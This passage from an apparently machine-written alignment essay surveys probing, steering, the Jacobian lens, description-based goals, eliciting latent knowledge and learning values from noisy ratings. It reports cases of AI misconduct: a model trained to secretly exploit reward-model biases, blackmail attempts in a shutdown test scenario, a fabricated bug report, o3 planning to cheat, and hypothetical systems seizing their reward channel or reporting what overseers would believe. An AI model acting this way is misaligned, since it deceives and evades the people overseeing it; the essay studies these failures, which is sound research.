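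In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the probes trained on explicit cues scored 0.99 on text with such cues and 0.43 on natural text. In two other models, the scores fell from 0.98 to about 0.40. Probes trained on Llama's activations from natural text scored 0.70 on natural text and 0.72 on the explicit cues. Any probe may lose accuracy when the kind of text changes, but because these probes did not, much of what the first ones learned was probably the cue itself. The correct answers for natural text came from the model's own replies to multiple-choice questions about the user, so the 0.70 measures how well a probe recovers the model's impression of someone, whether or not that impression is accurate.

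### Changing the representation

A probe that passes every test on new examples may still have found something that the network never uses. To check, researchers change the representation and see whether behaviour changes as they predicted. The simplest change, called steering, adds a multiple of the direction *v* to the activation while the network is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If *v* represents the father's wish for a handrail, adding it should make the robot predict that he would welcome one, and subtracting it should make the robot predict that he would refuse. Its forecasts about wet stairs should not change. If *v* represents only the word, the robot may just mention handrails more often. Researchers compare the result with that of adding a random vector of the same size, because any large enough change will disturb a network. Passing this test shows that a representation affects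 certain outputs, but researchers need separate tests to determine whether the entire system acts for the father's sake.

Many probes pass a test of this kind. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes a test for probes meant to read a language model's internal states. Researchers steered the model's answers to 20 opening messages, and another model judged which of two answers was nearer to the intended state. The judge's accuracy rose with stronger steering in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and concept.

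The direction that detects a concept best is often a poor one to steer with. Suppose that an activation's first number rises by 1 when people flourish and by another 1 when the soundtrack is cheerful, while the second number records only the soundtrack. If cheerful music is equally common in examples with and without flourishing, the difference of means is (1, 0). This direction makes mistakes as a detector because music raises the score. The direction (1, −1) subtracts the music's contribution and detects flourishing perfectly. But (1, 0) is better for steering, because adding it to an activation changes only what the network represents about flourishing, while adding (1, −1) also changes what it represents about the soundtrack.

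Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in three language models from different families. They built a range of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where *Σ* describes how the activations vary among examples with the same label and *I* is the identity matrix. A small *λ* corrects for that variation, as (1, −1) corrects for the music. A large *λ* gives the plain difference of means. To keep the comparison fair, they steered each direction just hard enough to cause the same amount of change in the model's predictions on unrelated text.

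For truthfulness and positive sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, a direction partway along the range had a 27 to 56% stronger effect than the difference of means, but the gain shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for both tasks.

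*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how a model chooses between conflicting instructions, found a larger gap. The direction that best separated the cases raised the study's measure of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour only from 0.132 to 0.156, and the model began to refuse requests and repeat itself. The average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, raised the measure to 0.530. Averaging may have helped by cancelling what was specific to each type of conflict, much as a varied set of contrast pairs would.

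Holmov and colleagues trained for reading and steering together. They used two frozen copies of the same model. One copy received a conversation, and a learned matrix *A* compressed its activation *h* from roughly 4,000 numbers to 128. The other copy received only a question about the user, such as his or her gender or how much the user trusts AI. A second matrix *B* added the compressed description to that copy's activation *k*:

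$$v = A h, \qquad k' = k + B v$$

They adjusted *A* and *B* until the copy without access to the conversation gave the same answers about the user as the model with access. Since *v* was the copy's only source of information about the user, *v* had to contain what the answers depended on.

To steer the model, the researchers averaged *v* for two groups of users, subtracted one average from the other and added the result through *B*. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of the model's answers to the intended ones, compared with 21% for a difference of means taken from the full activations and 13% for a random direction. The advantage was smaller in the other two models. In open-ended use, changing the model's representation of a user's income from middle to low shifted its travel advice towards cheaper options. Holmov and colleagues also report that changing the model's representation of the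 user's intent can change whether it refuses the same harmful request.

This is good evidence that some language models contain a model of the user that affects what they do. The user model isn't precise enough for a planner to use. Changing one attribute in Llama changed answers about the other twelve 37% of the time on average. Some of that may be reasonable inference, since education and income are related, but it would be hard to trust a robot that revised its estimate of the father's hearing whenever someone edited its record of his wish for a handrail. The attributes are also broad traits, and most of them describe who a user is more than what he wants.

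If different learners form the same concepts, as Wentworth expects, designers might be able to find a concept in one system and transfer it to others. Sadeghi and Becker tried this by fitting a linear map between the activations of each pair of models on neutral text. Transferred probes achieved 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Steering directions transferred less well than probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. Models may be more similar in which activations indicate a concept than in what changing those activations does.

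### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

All these methods require someone to choose the concepts, the examples or the questions, or to name features afterwards. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use the model's own vocabulary instead. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, they asked how a small change to an activation in one layer would affect the final layer, now or at any later token. They averaged the answer over a thousand prompts:

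$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

The researchers combine this matrix with the one the model uses to turn its final activation into words, which gives a direction for every token. An activation that points in the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" at some point. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of such derivatives. It can list the words that an activation favours even if the model never writes them.

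For example, the model completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is not in the prompt or the answer, but it appears in the lens partway through the network. When the researchers replaced the activation's "spider" component with an equivalent "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

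The lens also shows that only a small part of a representation may matter for a given purpose. For each unspoken step, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction without using the lens, then split it into a part that the lens directions could account for and a remainder. The first part held only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer to the predicted one in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented it from acting through the lens directions. If a designer finds a difference-of-means direction for "what the father wants", most of that direction may therefore play no part in the reasoning of interest.

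Which part matters depends on the task. The researchers gave the model eight passages in various languages. The name of the language, such as Spanish, appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in its language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also noticed a French sentence placed in the middle, as it had before the change.

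In the handrail example, testing the robot's answers isn't enough. Editing the "handrail" concept might change everything the robot tells the daughter about her father without changing its plans, so the designers have to check the plans after making the edit. A tidying habit that training had made automatic might not use these directions at all.

Some of the experiments come closer to motivation. In one, the model read a history of choices between A and B, learned that the latest choice had made it "happy" or "sad", and had to choose again. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the two patterns reversed the choice. The model had evidently turned the reported outcome into a strategy that determined its choice. The feelings were part of the prompt, so the experiment does not locate a value function that the model already has and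 uses in its own planning.

The researchers also examined a model that others had trained to secretly exploit supposed biases in reward models, which are learned functions that score outputs by predicted human preference. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens as the model began to answer, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The words look like a trace of what the model was pursuing, though they reflect the *concept* of reward, which is different from an internal signal that scores plans. Training had also taught the model about reward models and their biases, so there were convenient words for its aim. An aim that no single word describes could be much harder to see.

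An AI's good behaviour can depend on a different concept from the one its designers intended. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that learns of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut it down. As the model read the scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the directions for such words. It still refused on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs, so recognising the test only partly explains its behaviour.

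Gurnee and colleagues also tried to add concepts to a model's memory. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it to answer with reflections based on written ethical principles. They never trained its behavior in the tasks. In a later test, the model had to report on a search for software bugs in which an agent had made up a bug. Although nobody asked the model to reflect, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale where 1 means presenting the made-up bug as real. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in the lens, and removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22. The same removal had no effect on the original model. In a second test, which used role-play with a hidden instruction to deceive, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

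This result is the closest of these to what the robot's designers need, because concepts the model could put into words came to affect what it did. It concerns honesty in reports, which a model can express in one familiar word. Finding a concept and then directly raising its value is a separate technique.

The lens needs only one matrix per layer and no labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder takes far more compute to train but can contain features that no single token names. Because the lens works through words, it can also make a concept hard to distinguish from its name. In experiments where researchers told the model what to think about, merely mentioning a concept could make it appear in the lens almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it. "Handrail" might appear because the robot is considering what the father needs or because the daughter has just used the word.

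### What kind of thing to look for

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth writes that if a few neurons, or some other simple pattern, corresponded to human values, researchers could find it by studying the trained network in this way, and the alignment problem would be "basically solved". He doubts that it will be so easy, partly because we don't know the "type signature" of what we are looking for. In programming, a type signature specifies what a function takes in and what it gives back. Researchers who don't know it might look at a representation of human values and not recognise it.

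A direction maps an activation to one number, which suits a question such as whether a scene contains a handrail. But what the father wants involves at least a person and an outcome, and usually a comparison with other outcomes. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens lists active concepts without showing how they fit together. "Father", "daughter", "want" and "handrail" could all appear on the list whether the father wants a handrail or his daughter wants one for him against his wishes, and the robot would need a different plan in each case.

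What a person wants also includes amounts, such as how much safety the father would give up for his pride. In one set of experiments with the lens, swapping one country for another worked most reliably, and swapping number words worked poorly. The model may handle small numbers in another way, or the directions for number words may not match how it represents quantities. Either would make a trade-off harder to read than a topic.

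The choice of target concept also matters here. A network trained on many family conversations might well have a pattern in its activations for "he would ask for this". It may not already have one for "he would agree to this after thinking it over", because it has to work through his likely reasoning to reach an answer. In that case the concept is more like a procedure the network can carry out than an item in its memory, and designers would have to ask the network a question before there was anything to read.

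## Reaching the concept through descriptions and questions

Designers who can't find the target concept by inspecting a network can describe it in words and let the system work out what the words refer to. They can also ask the system a question, such as "Would the father want this?", and use the answer. Both methods rely on the system having learned to connect words with the world roughly as people do.

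### From a sentence to a direction

In 2019, Charlie Steiner analysed a scheme for specifying an AI's goal through descriptions. A crude version is easy to build. Designers connect a camera to a program that captions images, and reward the camera's controller when the caption matches a word they typed. If the word is "cat", the controller will point the camera at cats. Steiner remarks that getting it to point the camera at what is best in life is much harder.

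A network can get every training example right while using a concept that no person would recognise. A classifier might identify dogs by the texture of their fur, then fail on a hairless dog or a fur rug. A network could learn "human values" just as badly, from superficial features that happen to accompany them in the examples. Steiner proposed pushing the system to form concepts that match words, since words follow the distinctions people make.

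His scheme gives text and the world one shared representation. If *O* is what the sensors receive, *S* is the system's internal state and *T* is a passage of text, the system learns four functions:

$$E_O : (O_t, S_t) \to S_{t+1} \qquad D_O : (O_t, S_t) \to O_{t+1}$$

$$E_T : T \to S \qquad\qquad D_T : S \to T$$

The sensory encoder *E_O* combines the previous state with each new observation, so it can keep track of things that are out of view, such as the stairs when the robot is in the kitchen. A goal can then concern the house itself and not just the camera image. The text encoder *E_T* turns a passage into a state of the same kind, and the two decoders turn states back into predicted observations or text. Steiner wanted the sensory and text sides to share associations between words and things but not their dynamics, because the way one sentence follows another differs from the way one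 moment in a house follows another.

Predicting the next observation forces the state to contain facts about the world, and reconstructing a sentence from its encoding forces the state to contain what the sentence expresses. Neither task guarantees that reading "there is a handrail on the stairs" produces a state near the one produced by seeing the handrail. The system therefore also trains on translation, using scenes that people have paired with descriptions. Steiner expected the first two tasks to reduce the number of pairs needed.

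After training, the designers encode a description such as "human values satisfied" and have the planner choose actions that make the state of the world resemble it. In the simplest version, the score is

$$g = E_T(\text{description}), \qquad V(s') = g \cdot s'$$

The description works as a direction because it leaves almost every detail unspecified. Countless houses fit "the father is safe on the stairs", whatever their wallpaper, so the planner has no single state to reach. The vector *g* instead gives the planner an axis along which some states fit the description better than others. Steiner calls this the axis of goodness.

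The idea has some affinity with *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), which proposes that human values are mainly socially constructed and exist in the brain as webs of linguistic associations, in an approximately linear space. If so, a verbal description is a natural way to reach a value. The essay also proposes that these values are only loosely tied to innate drives, which would make words a poorer guide to what the father feels when he grips a rail.

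Steiner rejected the wording "You did what we wanted" because a system could satisfy it by changing what people want. He preferred something like "human values as of 2020", with additions such as friendship, learning and enjoyment. *Natural language alignment* reports that almost every safety researcher its author consulted objected that a short command contains too little information to align a powerful system. The essay answers that the system's rich understanding of language can supply the rest. This is reasonable, because a short command can pick out a concept the system has already learned, just as a postcode can pick out a street without describing it. But the command won't help if what the system learned in training is wrong.

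Steiner hoped that the shared space would contain enough common sense for small errors in *g* to do little harm, but they could still matter. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, the first measuring how safe and comfortable the father is and the second how often he says so. The correct direction is (1, 0), but the encoder produces (1, 0.1). A handrail leads to the state (1, 0) and scores 1. If the robot only coaxes him into praising the house all day, the state is (0, 20) and scores 2. The error would hardly affect a choice between ordinary plans, where the second number stays small, but a planner that searches widely will find plans that make it large.

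### Seizing the text channel

A reader of Steiner's post objected that the system could control the text instead of the world. During training, descriptions reach it through some physical channel, such as a keyboard. If it aims for the state associated with "you did what we wanted", an excellent plan is to take over the keyboard and send itself that sentence. Changing the sentence doesn't help, because the system could send itself the new one just as easily. Training the part that predicts text separately from the part that predicts observations doesn't help either.

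Steiner agreed that the problem was serious and traced it to the translation task, which is supervised, meaning that people supply the correct answer for each example. The most accurate way to predict which description will accompany a scene is to model the process that produces descriptions, including the keyboard and the person typing, and a system that did this would treat "human values satisfied" as a fact about the keyboard.

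He replied that the other training tasks push the opposite way. They are unsupervised, so they use text and observations that nobody has paired, and they reward the system for compressing both into one representation. That works best where language and the world share patterns. Across a large body of writing, a scene in which a machine guards a keyboard resembles the scenes people describe that way more than the ones they describe as people living well. The system should therefore encode a seized channel as a seized channel, whatever sentence comes through it.

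This is a real consideration, but Steiner did not claim it settles the question. He noted that with unlimited computing power, unsupervised learning would also discover how the text depends on the physical channel, and he was unsure whether that mattered. He couldn't simply drop the supervised pairs, because they specify the intended correspondence between words and world far more efficiently, and unsupervised training alone might produce a different one. So the outcome depends on the balance between the tasks, which he did not work out.

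Overall, he thought the scheme would help with everyday translation, such as turning "Charlie wants to go to the gym" into sensible actions, but he doubted that it would model people as they want to be modelled, because the training doesn't involve asking them. He also thought that having a planner maximise agreement with a description relies too heavily on the concept, and he looked for a way of making decisions that would rely on it less.

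### Two reporters with the same answers

Questions depend less on a single phrase than a description does, because a designer can ask about each plan separately and ask for details. But the answers help only if they report what the system has worked out, and they may not. A language model trained to continue text will deny a fact it otherwise relies on if a denial is the more probable continuation. *Article review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* gives the extreme example of an AI insisting, in Danish, that it speaks no Danish.

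*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of training a model to report what it knows about events that people can't observe. In its example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor takes the video so far and a proposed series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate these forecasts, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and a planner searches for actions with a high predicted rating.

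Many of the possible plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a picture of it, and the forecast video would still look perfect. But the predictor could hardly have forecast the video correctly without representing the swap or the tampering somewhere, and a person who knew about either would reject the plan. Much simpler systems have already fooled people who judged them by video. In work that Amodei and colleagues described in 2017, evaluators sometimes thought a simulated robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it.

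To extract the hidden knowledge, the designers add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer, for instance because a weak AI chose the actions and any tampering was obvious. They hope it will also answer correctly in cases nobody can check.

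At least two reporters would do perfectly in that training. The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The predictor might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space, whereas a person thinks of the diamond as being "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator looks through the points, finds the diamond and gives the matching answer. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them. If *z* is everything the predictor has computed, *v* the forecast video and *a* the actions, then

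$$r_{\text{translator}} = f(z), \qquad r_{\text{simulator}} = h(v, a)$$

where *f* translates the predictor's knowledge and *h* is the human judgement that also produced the training labels. On every training case *f(z)* = *h(v, a)*, so the two make the same number of errors, namely none. They differ only when the video would deceive a person. And if the people labelling the data make a few mistakes, the simulator does *better* in training, because it reproduces the mistakes.

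The same thing could happen in the father's case. Suppose the daughter supplies the training answers to "Would he want this?" One reporter learns to output what the robot's model of the father implies, and another learns to output what the daughter would think. She knows him well, so the two reporters agree throughout training. Later he slips on the stairs and hides the bruise from her, but the robot has seen it and predicts that he would now be glad of a rail. The first reporter answers yes, while the second answers no because the daughter still believes he would be offended.

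The father's wishes are also a harder subject than the diamond. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if it is clearly wrong and the model both understands the question and knows better. There is a definite answer to whether a diamond is in a room, but there may not be one to whether people would want something, if what they would ask for differs from what they would endorse on reflection. Christiano and colleagues suggest that honest answers to narrow factual questions may still be enough to define an acceptable goal. They also imagine an AI that forecasts society from principles that never mention any individual's preferences. It could predict people's statements well without containing anything that translates easily into what they want, and simulating a human answer might then be easier to learn than making that translation.

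### A remedy and the robber who defeats it

Christiano and colleagues examine remedies through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a situation where it would fail. The situation only has to be possible, not likely, because they want a method that would work even in the worst case.

An obvious remedy is to get better data by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other observers and then label the results truthfully. If the operator exploited a software flaw that the observers hadn't thought of, a reporter that imitated the observers would get the answer wrong. But a reporter that imitated someone who checks for every flaw a human could think of would get it right. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

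A second remedy uses the order in which the predictor works things out. The forecast video comes last, after the predictor has established the events that cause it. The human simulator needs the video, while the direct translator needs only the events. So the designers could charge the reporter for the computation behind whatever it reads:

$$\text{penalty} = C(\text{activations read}) + C(\text{reporter's own work})$$

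Without the second term, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which carry almost no penalty, and redo the whole calculation itself.

Suppose a robber tampers with the camera, takes the diamond and leaves behind a fake screen that later rips. Suppose also that the predictor needs 10 units of computation to reach the tampering, 40 to reach the theft and 100 to finish the video. The direct translator can answer "no, the diamond has gone" after 40 units. The human simulator needs all 100, because its answer depends on what a person will believe, which depends on whether the screen rips in view of the camera. Both answer correctly, but the translator gets a smaller penalty, so training should favour it.

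The breaker replies with a reporter that uses a shortcut. It answers "the diamond is safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will stay in the room or that a person will believe it has stayed. The two always go together in the training data, so the shortcut never causes an error there, and it saves computation whenever the second can be established first. If that happens even occasionally in training, this reporter does better than the direct translator.

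A more careful robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After 10 units, the predictor has reached the tampering. It has not yet determined whether he will go through with the theft, but either way no person will ever believe that the diamond is gone. The shortcut reporter therefore stops and answers that the diamond is safe. The honest reporter continues to 40 units and reports the theft. The penalty was supposed to favor honest reporting, but here it rewards a reporter that is wrong in exactly the case the designers care about.

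*Core assumptions of ELK* observes that the remedy also requires the predictor to compute facts one after another, in the same temporal and causal order that people use. A network might instead infer the final outcome first and then fill in the events leading up to it.

A real reporter might not learn to simulate people. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training on easy questions would produce honest answers to hard ones, since the predictor already models the situation. But their argument shows that a designer can't tell from good answers in training which reporter he has, so some later work goes back to the network's internals. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), which extends the approach, looks for patterns in a model's activations that reliably indicate the truth.

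Even a direct translator might not be enough. *Is ELK enough?* describes cases in which the diamond has a definite location that can be worked out from the plan, yet with some reasonable predictors an honest reporter would answer "yes" wherever the diamond was. This could happen if the predictor, which only has to get the video right, stops tracking the diamond once the video no longer depends on it. The reporter would then have no information about the diamond's location to translate. A robot trained to predict only what the father says might likewise have no information about a wish he never voices.

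### Written principles and a model as judge

Designers now often use one language model to judge another's output. They give the judge a situation, one or more possible responses and a written principle, such as "Prefer the plan that the person would endorse after thinking it over". The judge either rates each response or picks the one of two that fits the principle better. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares pairs of answers against written principles, and its choices are used to train a reward model. This lets designers get scores from the principles without having a person compare every pair.

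The approach depends on models having learned a good deal about moral judgement from text. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues tested whether they had in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, using a set of questions they built on justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. They suggested that a model that can predict widely shared moral judgements might one day steer a chatbot's answers or restrain an agent trained by reward.

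A written principle is easier to inspect than a direction in a network. If the daughter thinks the robot gives too much weight to her father's pride, she can change the wording of the principle. But the judge still has to interpret it, and the judge's verdict can depend on things unrelated to the plans.

The order of the options is the simplest to check. Suppose that a judge compares fitting a handrail with tidying the cushions. When the handrail comes first, the judge chooses it with probability 0.8. When the cushions come first, it chooses *them* with probability 0.6. It has picked whichever came first both times. To separate the two influences, let *ℓ* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for the probability *p* of choosing the first option, and assume that the judge's real preference *d* and its bias towards the first position *b* simply add:

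$$\ell_{\text{handrail first}} = d + b = 1.39, \qquad \ell_{\text{cushions first}} = -d + b = 0.41$$

Solving these gives *d* = 0.49 and *b* = 0.90. Without the position bias, the judge would choose the handrail about 62% of the time, but position affects its choice nearly twice as much as the difference between the plans does. A designer who asked only once would have recorded either a confident preference for the handrail or a moderate preference against it.

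Wording is harder to deal with because rewording a question may change its meaning. A judge whose verdict changes when "endorse after thinking it over" becomes "ask for" may be responding correctly to two different target concepts, but if the verdict changes when "father" becomes "dad", the judge has made an error. In the studies of predicted preferences, the language of the prompt and the choice of model both affected the results, and a judge that has to estimate what someone wants relies on the same knowledge as those predictions. Averaging over several phrasings would reduce errors from the prompt but not those from the model.

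Flattery can influence the judge through the person asking or through the description of a plan. The daughter might mention that she has always loved a tidy house, and the judge might agree with her instead of considering her father. Or the description of the cushion plan might say that it "respects his independence". Swapping the order of the plans doesn't remove this influence, because the praise stays with the plan. Designers can add the same phrase to each plan in turn and measure how much the verdict changes, but they can only test phrases they think of.

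A judge is also limited to the information it receives. If the description of a plan leaves out the loose carpet on the stairs, even a perfectly fair judge will approve the plan. The vault example has the same problem, with a video in place of the written description. A judge trained on human opinions may also have learned to predict what a person would say about the description, as the human simulator does.

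### What an answer establishes

If the system gives the same answer when designers rephrase the question and reorder the options, that is fairly good evidence that it has a stable way of producing the answer. If it is also right in cases where the people who supplied the training answers were wrong, that is evidence that it is doing more than imitating them. Such cases are hard to collect when the question is what someone wants, because the designers would need to know, for example, that the father later admitted to hiding his fall.

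A system's accurate answer about what people want may have no effect on what it chooses. For example, o3 planned to cheat on a task but still recognised that the user wouldn't want it to. This can also happen when an agent's written instructions tell it to do what people want. An assistant that asks its user what they want still has to act on the reply.

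## Picking out the concept with examples

Designers can also show the system examples of the target concept instead of describing it. People judge some plans, the system learns to predict their judgements, and the designers hope it does so using the concept they have in mind. But several concepts fit any set of examples. If the daughter approves of a handrail and disapproves of a loose rug, she may be judging by what her father wants, by what is safe or by what would impress a visitor. Which of these the system learns depends on the examples and the concepts it already has.

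### Learning from comparisons

Raters often compare options instead of scoring each one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues explain in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that the raters for ChatGPT compared several responses to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict which of two responses they would prefer. The assistant then learned to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

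The reward model gives each option *A* a score *r(A)*. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula from statistics, turns two scores into a prediction:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose fitting a handrail scores 2 and tidying the cushions scores 1. The gap is 1, and 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹) is 0.73, so the model predicts the daughter will choose the handrail 73% of the time. Whenever she does, training widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model gave to the cushions. Whenever she chooses the cushions, training narrows it in proportion to 0.73. On average, the gap stops moving when she chooses the handrail as often as the model predicts.

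The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1, so comparisons can't show whether either plan is any good. The formula also treats a rater's inconsistency as chance, but some of it may follow a pattern. If the daughter tends to choose whichever plan comes with a photograph, the reward model will learn to score plans with photographs higher.

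### Data that select a concept without revealing the raters

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth accepts that any data on what people want are only a proxy for what they want. With enough clean data, a system could learn exactly how the raters produce their ratings, including the role of photographs. He suggests that noisy data might prevent this.

If he is right about natural abstractions, a system trained for prediction already has a simple representation of human values before it sees any ratings. Reusing that representation is an easy way to predict most of the ratings. If the ratings are noisy enough, the system may never learn to model the raters instead, even though that would predict the ratings better. It would be using "an actual model of human values as a proxy for our proxy", where "our proxy" is the ratings.

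A few examples can be enough to select a concept that a learner already has. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay imagines a man pointing to two power outlets in turn while with a stranger who doesn't speak his language. The stranger will assume that he means power outlets, although "places to keep a screwdriver away from" fits just as well. Another reviewer argues that a system that has learned a lot from unlabelled observations needs fewer labels to learn any concept it can describe briefly in terms of what it already knows. This is useful because labels are scarce and unlabelled observations are plentiful.

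The ratings have to be good enough for the AI to learn that human values predict them, but too noisy for it to learn how the raters work. Wentworth warns that there may be no noise level that meets both conditions. The following example uses invented numbers to show what determines whether one exists.

Suppose that each label follows the raters' habits but has a 30% chance of coming out reversed. Three concepts compete to explain the labels:

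- "Raters' habits" fits better than anything else but is complicated.
- "Human values" disagrees with those habits on 2% of items and starts 10 bits ahead of them.
- A crude rival, such as tidiness, disagrees with the habits on 22% of items and starts 10 bits ahead of "human values".

A lead of 10 bits means that the system starts out treating one concept as 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as probable as the other, perhaps because the favored concept is simpler to express in terms of what the system has learned. To cancel this lead, the labels have to supply 10 bits of evidence, which is 6.93 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

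Evidence comes only from items on which two concepts disagree. If *e* is the noise rate, the label on such an item sides with the raters' habits with probability 1 − *e*, which multiplies the odds in their favour by (1 − *e*)/*e*. With probability *e* it sides with the other concept, which divides the odds by the same factor. The expected evidence per disputed item is therefore

$$(1-e)\ln\frac{1-e}{e} - e\ln\frac{1-e}{e} = (1-2e)\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

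This is 0.339 nats when *e* is 0.3. "Human values" loses this much to the raters' habits on 2 items in every 100, so its lead over them lasts for 6.93/(0.02 × 0.339), or about 1,000 examples. The crude rival disagrees with the habits on 20 more items in every 100 than "human values" does, so its lead over "human values" lasts for 6.93/(0.20 × 0.339), or about 100 examples. Between about 100 and 1,000 examples, "human values" is the best explanation the system has.

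| Noise in the labels | Examples that eliminate the crude rival | Examples that make the raters' habits win |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 13 | about 130 |
| 30% | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| 45% | about 1,700 | about 17,000 |

Noise multiplies both figures by the same amount, so it can widen an existing window but can't create one. If "human values" disagreed with the habits on 20% of items instead of 2%, the habits would overtake it after about 100 examples, but it would need about 1,000 to overtake the crude rival, so it would never lead. Wentworth expects most of the objectives that people use in training to match human values this poorly, so that even a little data separates the two.

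Large data sets are also a problem. With 100,000 comparisons at 30% noise, "human values" would need a head start of nearly 1,000 bits to stay ahead. Only errors the system can't predict count as noise. If the system can tell that the daughter answers carelessly when tired, those careless answers are part of her habits, and the real noise rate is lower. A neural network doesn't explicitly weigh hypotheses like this, so the figures show only how the quantities trade off.

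### Concepts that fit the labels better than values do

A reader of the essay objected that a system very good at prediction will also have a concept of what people *say* about values, and probably several, one for each group of people. If the ratings depend on what people say, these concepts will match the ratings better than the concept of values does, and having more of them makes it more likely that one will match best. In the illustration, the raters' habits started 10 bits behind "human values". But a language model learns from what people say, so its concept of what people say might start level with "human values", and the ratings would then favour it from the beginning.

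Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expects the path to fail even if natural abstractions exist. He said his estimate for this step more or less came from it. If a system has a simple representation of human values, he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that training selects that representation. Multiplying that by the 70% chance he gives to such a representation existing yields 7 to 14%, close to his figure of about 10% for the whole path. He roughly halves that figure for the long term, because the first aligned system would have to align its successors.

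He gave two reasons for not setting the chance even lower. He thinks that natural abstractions are sparse, so few of them lie close to human values, although he had not written up the argument. Developers can also try different training objectives and keep the systems that seem to do what people want. But this selects systems by how they appear, and the failure he most expects is a system that only looks right. One of the essay's reviewers considered even 10% much too high.

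That reviewer also asked who could supply the labels. If "human values" means what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, the reviewer would not recognise ten examples of it. The daughter has a milder form of this problem. She can label what her father would ask for, but she may be no better than the robot at judging what he would accept after thinking it over.

### Strong models with weak teachers

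Burns and colleagues, working at OpenAI, ran an experiment close to Wentworth's argument. They trained a small language model on correct answers to a task and used it to label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The larger model could learn to imitate the small one, or it could use what it had already learned about the task. They measured how much of the gap between the two models it recovered:

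$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{large model with weak labels} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model with correct labels} - \text{small model}}$$

The result is 0 if the large model does no better than its teacher and 1 if the wrong labels don't hurt its performance. On language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. The task closest to learning what people want, of those tested, was predicting which ChatGPT response people preferred. On that task, they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

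In the preference task too, when the two models differed greatly in size, the large model's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to fit the teacher's errors. This happened before it had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

Making the intended concept more prominent in the large model beforehand helped. The researchers first trained the model to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without showing it which responses people preferred, and this raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 points. On the language tasks, they rewarded the model for confident answers even when these contradicted its teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly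 80%.

Larger models also copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones. But Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human teachers, because a language model has no particular reason to have learned a smaller model's errors, whereas its training data are full of human mistakes. The experiment also used models from 2023 and earlier, and models that predict people better will imitate their raters more easily.

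### Goals that fit every training example

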